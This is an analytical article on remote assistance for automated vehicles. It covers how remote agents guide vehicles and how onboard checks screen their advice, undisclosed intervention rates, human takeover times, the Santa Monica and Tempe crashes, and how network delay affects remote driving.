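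When a vehicle needs a path, the remote operator can draw one or choose one. *Survey on Teleoperation Concepts for Automated Vehicles* (Majstorović, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) describes both methods. In waypoint guidance, the operator clicks points on a camera image or a map, and software fits a path through them. The vehicle's planner tries to follow that path while allowing for the objects it perceives, so the actual route can deviate from the points. In interactive path planning, an algorithm generates many feasible paths, groups similar ones, and offers the operator the best of each group. The vehicle adjusts the chosen path to keep clear of obstacles and then drives it.

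*Introducing ROADS* (2025) compared these methods in simulated roadworks scenes. Participants rated choosing a suggested path above waypoint guidance and trajectory guidance on every measure. Trajectory guidance is a form of remote driving in which the operator also sets the speed. However, the simulator always offered at least one correct path. A real vehicle may request help because its planner has found none, and the agent then has to draw one.

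An agent can also correct the vehicle's perception. In what Majstorović and colleagues call perception modification, the operator outlines an object, and the vehicle then treats that area as either free space or an obstacle. An agent could use this method to mark the empty bag as free space. *Evaluation of Teleoperation Concepts to solve Automated Vehicle Disengagements* (2024) presents the method as further reducing the operator's responsibility, since the vehicle does all of the planning. The operator has less to do, but all of that planning then depends on the operator's single judgement about the outlined area.

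The seven companies describe the replies and the onboard check as follows.

| Company | What the agent can send | What the ADS does with it, according to the company |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Answers, lane closures, a lane to use, a proposed path | Uses or rejects the advice, and refuses unsafe paths |
| Motional | Approval of the vehicle's plan, or a different path | Carries out the manoeuvre only if it is safe at that moment |
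| Zoox | An assessment of the scene, a suggested path | Ignores guidance that conflicts with reality or is unsafe |
| Aurora | Information or advice, for example at an unusual road closure | Acts on it only if and when it finds a safe way to |
| May Mobility | Approval or suggestion of a driving choice | Validates it, and can reject, adjust or delay it |
| Nuro | Limited, structured input | Overrides input that could create a safety risk |
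| Tesla | Advice, a changed path, short low-speed moves and, as a last resort, direct control | Accepts commands only within set limits, for example on speed and connection quality |

### What the onboard check can catch

In Waymo's example of the check, an agent suggested a path, but the ADS delayed taking it because it had detected a cyclist who would soon be in the way. Once the road was clear, the car backed up to make space, the agent proposed rejoining the lane, and the car did so.

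The check worked because the question had nothing to do with the cyclist. The ADS had detected the cyclist with its own sensors and predicted that the cyclist was about to enter the suggested path. The same check works whether the agent overlooked the cyclist or the cyclist arrived after the agent replied, so it also protects against advice that was right when the agent gave it. May Mobility also blocks expired commands, a cruder safeguard that works even if the vehicle's perception is poor.

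Motional states its rule more strictly. If the ADS detects an object in the planned path, it will not proceed, whatever the agent suggests. Taken literally, this lets an agent send the vehicle around the empty bag but never over it. The rule is safe, but it removes one of the most common arguments for having a human to ask. A company that wants agents to be able to approve driving over the bag has to let their answer override what the ADS has detected, which leaves the ADS much less information for checking that answer.

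Suppose the vehicle asks whether an object is solid and the agent wrongly replies that it is a bag. The vehicle asked because its own evidence did not settle the matter, and that same evidence is all that the check can compare with the reply. Let q be the probability, on the vehicle's evidence, that the object is solid, and let h be the probability that the agent answers correctly. If the agent's mistakes are independent of the vehicle's, then by Bayes' theorem

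P(solid, given the answer "bag") = q(1 − h) / [q(1 − h) + (1 − q)h].

Suppose a remote agent who is right 95 per cent of the time replies that an object is not solid. If the ADS had put the probability that the object was solid at 99 per cent, that probability is still 84 per cent after the reply, and the ADS should reject the advice. But at 99 per cent it would probably not have requested assistance. If it had started at 50 per cent, the kind of uncertain case that remote assistance is meant for, the probability falls to 5 per cent. The ADS would then have little ground for rejecting the reply, although the object is solid in one such case out of twenty. A setting strict enough to reject the reply at 5 per cent would also reject every correct reply of this kind, which would make the request pointless.

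The assumption of independence is optimistic because the agent sees the scene through the vehicle's own cameras. If a poor image misleads both the software and the agent, the agent's reply is less useful than the formula predicts.

The vehicle can look for new evidence, for example by creeping forward until its LiDAR gets a better view of the object's shape. This helps more with solid objects than with questions of meaning, such as which lane the cones close or whether a police officer's wave is for this car, because a closer view may not contradict a wrong answer. Zoox promises in its letter that a robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality", but the robotaxi can only compare the guidance with its own estimate of reality, which it was already unsure about. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey raises a similar objection, based on the case of the Waymo vehicle and the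 school bus.

Approvals have a different weakness. The vehicle proposes a plan, the agent approves it and the ADS checks it again, but only the agent's look at the video is independent of the ADS. If the ADS has missed a low obstacle, its plan and its check share the mistake, and the agent may assume that the vehicle would not propose a path with something in it. *Introducing ROADS* raises the questions of who would be to blame for a crash that followed a poor suggestion and whether the operator should have verified the path.

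Approaches also differ on whether anyone watches the vehicle carry out the advice. *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025) describes a version of waypoint guidance in which the operator confirms the final path and then monitors the vehicle as it drives. At Waymo, the agent returns to the pool once the ADS has the advice and proceeds. This makes better use of the agent's time, but nobody is watching to notice if the advice was wrong.

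Waymo says it confirms with every software release that the ADS refuses unsafe paths, but it does not describe the test cases. Paths with a cyclist in them would test the easier part of the problem. A harder test would give the ADS false answers to its questions and measure how often it acted on them.

### The rates that no company disclosed

Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies how often their vehicles start a remote assistance session, per mile or per trip, and in what proportion of sessions the human input changes the vehicle's driving plan. According to his office, none of them disclosed how often agents intervene.

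Waymo and Tesla withheld the figures as trade secrets, and Waymo said that releasing them would show competitors how its engineering is progressing. Nuro cited security, privacy and proprietary information. Aurora wrote that the frequency varies, called its operational details commercially sensitive, and offered a private briefing. May Mobility argued that its rate changes too quickly for past figures to be a guide, and that the numbers could mislead without a standard definition. Motional and Zoox gave no rate and no specific reason for leaving it out.

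Waymo also argued that the raw number of requests is not material to how well the ADS performs, because the ADS resolves most of them without help. This is a fair objection to using the raw number. If a car sends ten requests and withdraws nine, counting ten interventions would exaggerate its dependence on people. But the senator had also asked for the share of sessions that changed the driving plan, which would exclude the nine withdrawn requests, and Waymo withheld that too. May Mobility's complaint about definitions is similarly a weak reason to publish nothing, though it is a good reason to agree on a definition.

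Senator Markey objects that frequent human help would undermine the companies' claims to autonomy, and that the public and its regulators cannot judge the risks without knowing how often it happens. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, goes further. Futurism's *Tesla Admits Its Robotaxis Are Being Driven Remotely* quotes her telling Wired that companies have an incentive to hide these operations because the numbers would show "how not-capable these systems really are". She may be right about the motive, but checking her claim about the systems would require the numbers. In a letter asking the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration to investigate, Markey (2026) grants that remote operators are "not inherently unsafe" and may be an important redundancy. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* reports that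 he is also working on legislation.

Markey is right that request rates matter, but a high rate would not show that a vehicle is unsafe, because its engineers may have set it to request help readily. A low rate may mean that a fleet's software is excellent or that it seldom detects its mistakes. To tell which, a regulator would need both the request rate and the number of errors the vehicles did not flag.

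The only apparent measure of progress is in Motional's letter, which says that about 90 per cent of its remote interactions in 2022 were about getting past unusual static obstacles, compared with about 6 per cent now. Motional credits better lane changing and other avoidance manoeuvres, which makes some real improvement with static obstacles plausible. But it doesn't disclose the total number of interactions, so the percentages don't show whether its vehicles need less help overall. Suppose there were 1,000 interactions over a given distance in 2022, 900 of them about static obstacles. If the other 100 stayed constant, the static ones have fallen to about 6 and the total over the same distance to about 106. If the total is still 1,000, static obstacles account for 60 and all other interactions have grown from 100 to 940. Waymo says that its requests per mile have fallen materially, but gives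 no figure.

The missing rates also make it impossible to estimate how many wrong answers reach vehicles. Waymo's fleet drives more than 4 million miles a week. Suppose that agents answer wrongly 1 per cent of the time. If a car receives advice once every 10,000 miles, the fleet gets 400 answers a week, 4 of them wrong. If it receives advice once every 100 miles, the fleet gets 40,000 answers, 400 of them wrong. The letters are consistent with either rate of advice. Without the actual rates, outsiders also can't compare companies or work out how many agents a fleet needs.

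The companies evidently have much of this information. Waymo keeps request rates by city and time of day, and measures its agents by correctness and handling time. Motional records how long its agents take to connect and to resolve a request, and May Mobility searches a database of past sessions for ones an agent could have handled better. In 2025 Waymo had the certification company TÜV SÜD audit its remote assistance programme. The auditors confirmed that Waymo's practices follow an industry guideline, but Waymo's account of the audit includes no error rate.

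In his fourteen questions, Markey did not ask how often the ADS rejects an agent's advice, or how often it rejects advice that later proves wrong. All seven companies base their safety case on the ADS checking that advice, but none volunteered figures on those checks.

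## How fast people respond, and which driving errors are over sooner

A correct answer that passes every onboard check is still useless if the vehicle has already hit something. A person can prevent the harm only if

time to flag + response time + time to act < time before harm.

Timing starts when the problem first comes within range of the sensors. Time to flag is how long the software takes to mark its judgement as uncertain and send a request. Response time comes next, and for an occupant on call it is how long they take to resume driving after a takeover request. Time to act is how long the vehicle then needs to brake or steer. A supervising driver doesn't wait for a request, so the time to flag is how long that driver takes to notice the problem. Everyone else waits for a request, so if the software never flags an error, the time to flag is infinite.

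### The distance a reply costs

A car at 50 km/h covers 13.9 metres a second. If it holds its speed while a person takes five seconds to reply, it travels 69 metres before it starts to brake. Braking from a speed v at a deceleration a takes a distance of v²/2a, which is 14 metres at 7 m/s², a hard stop on a dry road. The table repeats the calculation for a motorway speed and adds a car whose software brakes by itself after half a second.

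| | 50 km/h | 120 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Distance covered during a five-second reply | 69 m | 167 m |
| Braking distance at 7 m/s² | 14 m | 79 m |
| Total with the five-second reply | 83 m | 246 m |
| Total if the software brakes after 0.5 seconds | 21 m | 96 m |

A car travelling at speed v with braking deceleration a must start braking within d/v − v/2a seconds of when it could first detect a stationary obstacle at distance d. At 50 km/h, this leaves 6.2 seconds for an obstacle 100 metres away, 3.3 seconds at 60 metres and 1.2 seconds at 30 metres. A reply that takes five seconds therefore arrives in time at 100 metres if the software flags the problem within about a second, but too late at 60 or 30 metres.

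On a motorway, sensor range also limits the time available to respond. The longest-range radar on Uber's 2018 test cars reached 180 metres, according to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the American agency that investigates transport accidents. At 120 km/h, a car that detects a stationary object at that distance has 3.0 seconds before it must brake. Newer sensors reach further, but the car often has to be closer to an object before its software can identify it.

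A car can slow down while it waits for a remote agent to reply. If it brakes gently at 2 m/s² from 50 km/h as soon as it flags the problem, it stops without help after 48 metres and about seven seconds. The reply then affects only how soon the trip resumes. This is the best way to use a remote agent, but it requires software that detects the problem at least 48 metres away and slows the car when uncertain.

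### Which problems can wait

Driving problems vary widely in how much time they leave a person to respond. The limits in this table are rough, and the entries apply to a competent person with working equipment.

| | Collision avoidance | Lane and right-of-way decisions | Blocked roads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | A child runs out from between parked cars | The lane markings conflict just before a junction | A parked van fills the lane |
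| Time before harm | Under about 2 seconds | Several seconds | Minutes, once the vehicle has stopped |
| Supervising driver | Sometimes, if already watching | Yes, if attentive | Yes |
| Occupant on call | No | Only with an early takeover request | Yes |
| Remote agent who advises | No | Only if the vehicle can slow or stop first | Yes |
| Remote driver | Only if already driving, and with added delay | If already driving, or connected early enough | Yes |

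A problem's place in this table depends on when the software detects it. A van parked across the lane counts as a blocked road if the car detects it from 100 metres away and stops. If the car first detects the van at 20 metres while travelling at 50 km/h, it has 0.4 seconds before it must brake, and the problem becomes collision avoidance. Better perception can therefore make human backup more useful by turning urgent problems into ones that can wait.

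### The Santa Monica collision

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car with nobody inside struck a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica, California. NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), says she got out of a car queuing in the opposite lane and crossed quickly in front of that car, behind a large SUV. The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h). It braked, hit her near its right headlight and stopped almost immediately. She walked to the kerb and reported minor injuries.

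Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) states that the system detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge, and that braking cut the car's speed to under 6 mph before contact. A car braking at 7 m/s² takes 0.7 seconds and less than 4 metres to slow from 17 to 6 mph. No remote agent could have looked at the scene, understood it and replied in that time.

After the collision, a Waymo agent in Novi, Michigan, contacted the emergency services and later directed the car to move to the kerb, where it stayed until the police arrived. Both tasks were useful, and neither had to be done within two seconds.

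Waymo adds that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit the girl at about 14 mph. This supports the idea that software should handle such emergencies alone, but the comparison is Waymo's own, and the NTSB's preliminary account gives no impact speed. The comparison also seems to assume that the human would have approached at the same speed as the car. The Santa Monica Daily Press' *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo-student collision near elementary school* reports that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration is asking whether the car was cautious enough so close to a school at drop-off time. The car was in a 25 mph zone, about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph zone.

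A vehicle's speed affects how much time there is to respond. A vehicle braking at 7 m/s² stops in 4.1 metres from 17 mph and in 1.4 metres from 10 mph. A company can ask people weeks in advance to choose lower speeds for streets near schools, so that their judgement comes in time. The agency is also examining Waymo's response after the impact, and NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* (2026) still listed its own inquiry as ongoing in April.

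### How quickly occupants take over

Researchers have studied people in the driver's seat far more than people at remote centres. They usually measure takeover time, the time from the takeover request until the person starts driving. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a systematic review, found that mean takeover times in different studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds. In 2.72 seconds, a car travels 38 metres at 50 km/h and 91 metres at 120 km/h.

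The same review cites 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers, whose average response times ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. The drivers may well have been testers who were already watching the road, in which case these times would be a poor guide to how quickly a commuter answering email would respond.

The largest comparison is *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), a meta-analysis of 129 studies. In these studies, people took over sooner, on average, when the situation was more urgent, when they had no device in their hands and no visual task, and when the request came as a sound or vibration. They were also faster if they had already taken over once in the same experiment. Age had no consistent effect. *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021) later used 519 mean takeover times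 from the meta-analysis, one for each experimental condition.

The effect of practice suggests that laboratory results are optimistic. A simulator participant expects something to happen within the hour, whereas the owner of a Level 3 car may go months without a takeover request. But some takeovers are slow because people see that the situation isn't urgent, so a long takeover time doesn't prove that they couldn't have been quicker.

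Averages also hide the slowest drivers, who matter most to a safety engineer. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, caution that the meta-analysis used mean times, so individual participants could have taken much longer. Response times also tend to vary more between people in conditions where the mean is longer. Eriksson and Stanton found takeover times from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds in non-critical situations, with a long tail of slow responses. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) cites their argument that researchers should report whole distributions.

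In *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk*, a simulator experiment, 30 participants drove through 18 scenarios and took over after 3.12 seconds on average (standard deviation 0.62 seconds). If the times followed a normal distribution, about one in forty would exceed 4.4 seconds. If they had a tail like Eriksson and Stanton's, a few would be far longer, and a system that allowed five seconds would fail in those cases.

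Even a quick occupant can't help if the system takes too long to request a takeover. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes tests of two real vehicles in situations at the limits of their lane-keeping systems. On average, one issued its takeover request 0.56 seconds before leaving the lane, and the other 0.47 seconds before. A driver who needed the average 2.72 seconds would have taken over more than two seconds after the car left the lane.

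### Touching the wheel and understanding the road

A person can grip the wheel before knowing what to do with it. A commuter might look up from a phone, take the wheel in two seconds and swerve around a stopped lorry into a lane where another car is overtaking. An experiment that timed only the takeover would record this as a fast one. For this reason, Martens and Zhang stress that their meta-analysis measured how quickly people took over, not how well.

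In the experiment with 30 participants, the distance to the car in front and that car's acceleration did not significantly affect how soon people reacted, but both affected how long they then needed to bring the vehicle under control. Measuring only reaction times would have missed this effect.

Studies that vary the warning time show the same gap. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* cites an experiment in which drivers reacted fastest with three seconds of warning, but with seven they reacted most safely and found the task least demanding. In another study, drivers reacted best overall with six seconds. Tan and Zhang concluded that drivers' situation awareness, their understanding of what is around them and what it is about to do, was best with 16 to 30 seconds.

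These figures measure different things, so no single one is the time a person needs to respond. Six or seven seconds may be enough to brake sensibly for an obstacle straight ahead, but choosing a gap in fast traffic takes longer because the person must also work out what is approaching from behind and how quickly.

UN Regulation 157 covers Level 3 lane-keeping systems. If the occupant does not respond to a takeover request, the regulation requires the vehicle to begin a manoeuvre to a minimal risk condition, normally no sooner than ten seconds after the request. The ADS keeps driving until then. At 120 km/h the vehicle travels 333 metres in ten seconds, so the ADS must either detect the reason for the request very early or be able to handle it alone. The regulation therefore requires the ADS to respond to an imminent collision itself.

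Ten seconds is several times the average takeover time and longer than the six or seven seconds that produced the best reactions. It is still shorter than the slowest takeovers and than the 16 to 30 seconds that gave drivers the best understanding of the road. It is a reasonable minimum time for the vehicle to wait before giving up on an occupant, but it isn't evidence that every occupant will be ready by then.

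### The Tempe crash and failed supervision

The crash in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018 is the best-documented case of a supervising driver failing to catch an error that the system did not flag. A Volvo that Uber had fitted with a developmental ADS killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night, away from any crosswalk. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* gives the probable cause as the vehicle operator's failure to monitor the road and the ADS because she was looking at her phone. It also cites Uber's weak oversight and risk assessment.

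The full NTSB report reconstructs the last seconds from the car's data.

| Seconds before impact | ADS | Vehicle operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects the pedestrian and classifies her as a vehicle | Has been looking down since about 6 seconds before impact |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Classification switches between "other" and "vehicle" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, not in the car's path | Looking down |
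| 1.5 | Classifies her as "other", partly in the path, and plans to steer around her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises an imminent collision and suppresses braking for one second | Looks up at about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and begins a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages as the operator takes over | Starts to steer |

Uber's software had detected something in the road for more than five seconds, but each time it changed the object's classification, it discarded the object's earlier positions. It therefore failed to predict that the pedestrian would walk into the car's path. It also could not predict that someone would cross there unless it first recognised a pedestrian, which it never did. A person would see a label that keeps changing as an obvious sign of doubt, but the software did not treat it as one and sent no alert.

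When the system did recognise the emergency, it was designed to rely on the operator to avoid the collision. Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 m/s² and added the one-second pause because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The operator got no alert during the pause. If avoiding the collision still required braking harder than the limit after the pause, the system would warn the operator and slow the car gradually, rather than brake as hard as it could to soften the impact. The alert came 0.2 seconds before the collision, less than a tenth of the average takeover time. Even an alert 1.2 seconds before it would have been too late for most people.

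An operator who watched the road instead of waiting for the alert could have responded sooner. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, about 74 metres from where it hit the pedestrian. The NTSB calculated that a driver who braked fully within 1.9 seconds of leaving the curve would have stopped in time, and estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to detect the pedestrian and respond. The operator spent 34 per cent of the time the car was moving looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show, and her longest glance lasted 26.5 seconds.

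About 19 minutes before the crash, the system sounded an alert that it was disengaging, and the same operator took manual control three seconds later. She responded normally when called on to take over, but she was very poor at supervising the car, which is what it needed from her at the time of the crash.

The NTSB describes prolonged distraction like hers as a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to monitor a system less carefully because it rarely fails. Its report cites research showing that people are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. Uber had also removed the second operator from its cars about five months earlier, and supervisors rarely reviewed video from the cameras facing the remaining operator.

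More recent crashes support this reading. In 2024, cars using Ford's BlueCruise, a hands-free Level 2 system, hit stationary vehicles on motorways in two fatal crashes. NTSB (2026) found that drivers' overreliance on the system contributed to both. The records show no braking or steering by driver or system just before either impact. Ford's driver monitoring missed glances away from the road and could not tell whether a driver was looking at the road or at a phone held in the same line of sight. Two crashes cannot show how often supervision fails, but they show that the problem extends beyond one employee of one company.

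Faster automatic braking might have helped more in Tempe than better supervision. Uber had switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own ADS was driving. In a simulation by Volvo, that system would have begun braking 1.4 seconds before impact. It avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo made the system and its simulation assumed perfect sensors, so the system would probably have performed less well in reality. After the crash, Uber kept the Volvo system active and stopped suppressing its own emergency braking, so software again handled the responses that had to be fastest.

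### What a remote agent needs to understand

Direct measurements of how long a remote agent needs to understand an unfamiliar scene are much harder to find than takeover times. Waymo's "matter of seconds" is too vague to substitute for them, and the experiments on drivers give only an indirect estimate.

The remote agent's job is easier than the occupant's in some ways, because the agent is already waiting for a request with the camera views at hand and doesn't have to put down a phone first. The request may also narrow the task to a single question, such as which lane the cones close. But the agent cannot feel the vehicle move and has not followed the trip, while an occupant who looks up from a book has at least been on the same road.

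A car travelling at 50 km/h would cover 97 metres in the seven seconds an agent may need to take in a simple scene. It would cover 222 to 417 metres if the agent needed the 16 to 30 seconds that gave drivers the best awareness. These distances are only illustrative, because the driver experiments measured how much warning people were given, not how long they needed to answer a question. They still suggest that an operator should plan for remote advice to take many seconds, plus any wait for a free agent, and should have the vehicle stationary or nearly so by the time it arrives.

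Stopping does not fix every problem, however, because the situation may change before a person responds. A parked van will still be there, but a gap in traffic may have closed.

### Answers that expire

Suppose a car is waiting to turn across a road, and an oncoming car is 60 metres away and approaching at 10 metres per second. The oncoming car will arrive in six seconds and the turn takes four, so the agent is right to answer "go". But if that answer takes effect three seconds later, the oncoming car will be only three seconds away when the turn begins, and the two may collide.

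*LAVQA* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposes showing the agent how the danger will change during the delay. The vehicle sends a short question, such as whether it can turn right before the cross-traffic arrives, and an overhead view of the scene. Software colours the parts of the road where the vehicle would risk a collision by the time it acted on the answer. As the delay grows, the coloured area spreads and moves with the traffic, leaving less room for a safe manoeuvre.

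Their model starts from τ, the total delay between the question and the resulting action, including both the person's thinking time and the network. If the agent chooses an action a at time t, its safety is the probability that the vehicle and the obstacle will not overlap when the action takes effect:

S(a, τ) = P(the area of the vehicle and the area of the obstacle do not overlap at time t + τ).

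To estimate collision risk, the software represents each obstacle's future position as a mixture of probability distributions, one for each way it might move, such as a car continuing or turning at a junction. For every square on the map, the software takes the highest collision probability for a vehicle anywhere in that square. If there are several moving obstacles, it considers only the nearest. The vehicle's planner also rejects answers that are out of date or physically impossible, such as a waypoint the vehicle has already passed.

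An action counts as safe if S(a, τ) is above 1 − λ, where λ is the highest acceptable collision probability. Xie and colleagues set λ at 0.3 in their test, which would let the vehicle make a manoeuvre with almost a 30 per cent chance of a collision. That is much too permissive for a real road, but it let them compare the two methods under the same rule.

They tested the method in CARLA, a driving simulator, with one moving obstacle in each of three situations: merging in front of oncoming traffic, turning right and turning left. The vehicle drove straight for 5 seconds, merged or turned for 2.5 seconds and then continued for 2 seconds. They ran 100 trials of each configuration, varying the starting positions and speeds. A program acted as the remote agent. If the collision probability available to it was above the limit, it blocked the manoeuvre and the vehicle braked at once. In the baseline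 version, the program assessed the current scene as if its answer would take effect immediately.

| Share of trials ending in a collision | Delay | Baseline | LAVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge | 200 ms | 100% | 16.0% |
| Merge | 300 ms | 100% | 37.0% |
| Merge | 400 ms | 100% | 66.0% |
| Right turn | 200 ms | 80.8% | 9.0% |
| Right turn | 300 ms | 82.8% | 34.0% |
| Right turn | 400 ms | 97.3% | 72.8% |
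| Left turn | 200 ms | 46.0% | 12.0% |
| Left turn | 300 ms | 49.0% | 16.3% |
| Left turn | 400 ms | 53.8% | 37.1% |

The reported 8.9-fold reduction in collisions (8.98 before rounding) is for the right turn at 200 milliseconds, where the rate fell from 80.8 to 9.0 per cent. At 400 milliseconds, the reduction in the same situation was 1.34-fold, and nearly three quarters of the trials still ended in a collision. The baseline rates are very high because the scenarios were built to produce conflicts, so they don't measure how often such collisions would happen in traffic.

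The delays are a bigger problem for applying this result to remote assistance, because nobody can receive a picture of an unfamiliar junction, understand it and send an answer in 400 milliseconds. Xie and colleagues also drew maps for delays from 0.5 to 2.5 seconds, but they did not report collision rates for them, and the trend between 200 and 400 milliseconds is discouraging. No people took part in the test, so it is also unclear whether a human agent would read the coloured map correctly, or would take longer to answer because there was more to look at. The results count only collisions, so they don't show how often the vehicle braked when it could safely have gone.

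The idea behind the map is still right, because an agent who ignores the delay will approve manoeuvres that are no longer safe. But for delays of several seconds, changing the question put to the agent would be better than improving the picture. In one example from Xie and colleagues, a lane is closed ahead and the vehicle asks whether it should use the left lane. The correct answer is "yes" when the vehicle asks but "wait" after the delay, because of the other traffic. The agent could instead confirm that the left lane is the open one, which will probably remain true for hours, and let the ADS choose when to move into it.

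## Remote driving and the effect of network delay

A remote agent who only names the open lane leaves the ADS to choose when to move. A remote driver has to choose the moment and then keep steering, using video that is already slightly out of date. Each correction goes round a loop:

1. A camera on the vehicle captures a frame. At 30 frames a second, a change can wait up to 33 milliseconds for the next frame.
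2. An encoder compresses the frame so that it fits through a mobile connection.
3. The uplink carries it to the remote centre.
4. A computer decodes the frame and a screen shows it.
5. The remote driver sees the car drifting and turns the wheel.
6. The downlink carries the command back to the car.
7. A motor turns the car's front wheels, and the car changes course.

A remote driver sees the result of a command only when a later video frame arrives over the network. The driver also can't feel the car swerve or brake. The German Aerospace Center (DLR, 2025) has studied whether feedback on the car's movements helps.

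### Where the delay arises

In *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis*, Cauchi, Solida and colleagues (2026) measured part of this loop in Modena, Italy. A car averaging 30 km/h streamed video simultaneously over 5G and ITS-G5, a short-range radio link to roadside units. The network delay was typically 18 to 20 milliseconds over 5G and 2 to 3 milliseconds over ITS-G5.

The rest of the video chain was much slower. In a laboratory, Cauchi and colleagues flashed a light in front of the camera and timed how long it took to appear on the screen. Most results were between 150 and 160 milliseconds. They put the total delay at 162 to 178 milliseconds and call this viable, although they also write that remote driving systems typically aim for 100 to 150.

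That total covers only the time taken to get the video to the driver, not the driver's reaction, the downlink or the steering. *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025) describes another trial, in which the car's steering lagged behind the remote driver's commands by up to 750 milliseconds, mostly because of the vehicle's own control system and steering mechanism. A faster network would have made little difference in either trial. The researchers in the 2025 trial considered their system safe only below 20 km/h.

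### Why delay destabilises steering

Suppose a remote driver is trying to keep a car in the middle of a lane. The car is y metres off centre, and the driver points it back towards the centre at an angle of g radians for each metre of error. If the car's speed is v and the delay around the whole loop, including the driver's reaction, is τ, then for small angles the error changes at the rate

dy/dt = −v g y(t − τ).

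When the car reaches the centre, the driver is still correcting the car's error from τ seconds earlier and may steer past the centre. In this model, the car settles without overshooting if vgτ is at most 1/e (about 0.37). Above that it weaves, and above π/2 (about 1.57) each swing is wider than the last. The table uses g = 0.1, a correction of about 6 degrees for each metre of error.

| Speed | Distance covered in 300 ms | Loop delay at which weaving begins | Loop delay at which the swings grow |
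|---|---|---|---|
| 16 km/h (10 mph) | 1.3 m | 0.82 s | 3.5 s |
| 50 km/h | 4.2 m | 0.26 s | 1.1 s |
| 120 km/h | 10 m | 0.11 s | 0.47 s |

These are not limits for real cars, because people look ahead and steer more gently at speed. But the model shows why the same delay can be harmless in a car park and serious on a main road. It also shows that a driver who corrects more gently can tolerate a longer delay, but the car then stays off course for longer, which is a problem in a narrow lane or when something steps into the road.

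Network delay also impairs software that drives remotely. *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency* (2026) studied automatic lane keeping from camera images over a delayed connection and found that performance declined nonlinearly as the delay grew.

A remote driver can learn to steer early to allow for a constant delay. If the delay jumps between 100 and 400 milliseconds, a correction timed for one value comes too early or too late for the other. The receiving computer can hold video frames briefly and release them at an even rate, but this replaces a variable delay with a longer constant one.

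Lost data has a similar effect, because the picture freezes or breaks up while the car keeps moving. Many video formats encode a frame as changes from earlier ones, so one lost packet can spoil several frames. At 50 km/h, a car travels 7 metres during a half-second freeze. In Modena, nearly all the 5G data arrived on most stretches, but only about 90 per cent arrived in streets lined with tall buildings and at complex junctions. In a few places the connection was too poor to record.

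Network problems affect remote advice less than remote driving because the ADS runs the steering loop inside the car. If a message naming the open lane reaches a stopped car 300 milliseconds late, the car sets off 300 milliseconds late. In its letter to the senator, Waymo gives this difference in sensitivity as its reason for not using remote driving. Advice about moving traffic can still be out of date when it arrives, but the ADS is steering from current sensor data.

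### The 300-millisecond figure

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey writes that research suggests a latency of only 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. It cites *Teleoperation* (Neumeier, Wintersberger and colleagues, 2019), a study of 28 people in a driving simulator. Participants drove several courses, including a long route, a winding one, a course around pylons and a parking task (Neumeier, 2023, *Enabling Teleoperated Driving in Everyday's Traffic Scenarios*). The researchers measured how well participants drove and used a standard questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index, to measure how demanding they found it.

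A delay of about 300 milliseconds was enough to make people drive worse, and added delay also raised their perceived workload. Varying the delay did not necessarily make driving worse, but Cauchi and colleagues cite other research in which people coped better with small, steady delays than with highly variable ones. Both findings can be true if the effect depends on how much and how quickly the delay varies, but together they make it hard to set a limit on variation from the simulator study alone.

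The study also doesn't establish 300 milliseconds as a fixed danger point. It found worse driving in a simulator, which is not a measurement of crash risk on a road, and an effect at 300 milliseconds does not show that a shorter delay is safe. Other experiments put the change in slightly different places:

- Lim, Hwang and colleagues tested 20 people with delays from 0 to 900 milliseconds and found that performance held steady up to 300.
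- *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (2025) used a small mobile robot rather than a car. Both speed and accuracy first fell significantly between 200 and 300 milliseconds. Between 400 and 500 people slowed no further, which the researchers took as the limit of their ability to compensate. The reported statistics correspond to only ten participants.

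Other published estimates of tolerable delay range from 170 milliseconds, above which some researchers found worse performance, to 500 milliseconds for simple tasks at low speed. The estimates may differ partly because studies count delay differently. For example, Trautmannsheimer, Azab and Diermeyer (2026), in *Driving Through the Network*, specify 100 or 300 milliseconds of *added* latency, so their drivers also experienced whatever delay the simulator already had. They also varied the video bitrate, because a prompt picture is of limited use if the driver can't make out what it shows.

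The evidence supports treating a delay of a few hundred milliseconds as a warning sign, but a limit that depends on the car's speed would make more sense than a single number. Neumeier proposes an algorithm that recommends a lower speed as latency rises, based on the distance to the vehicle ahead, the braking distance and the sharpness of curves. A much simpler version would cap the distance the car covers during the delay. With a cap of 2 metres, the car could travel at 48 km/h with a delay of 150 milliseconds, but only 24 km/h with a delay of 300 milliseconds.
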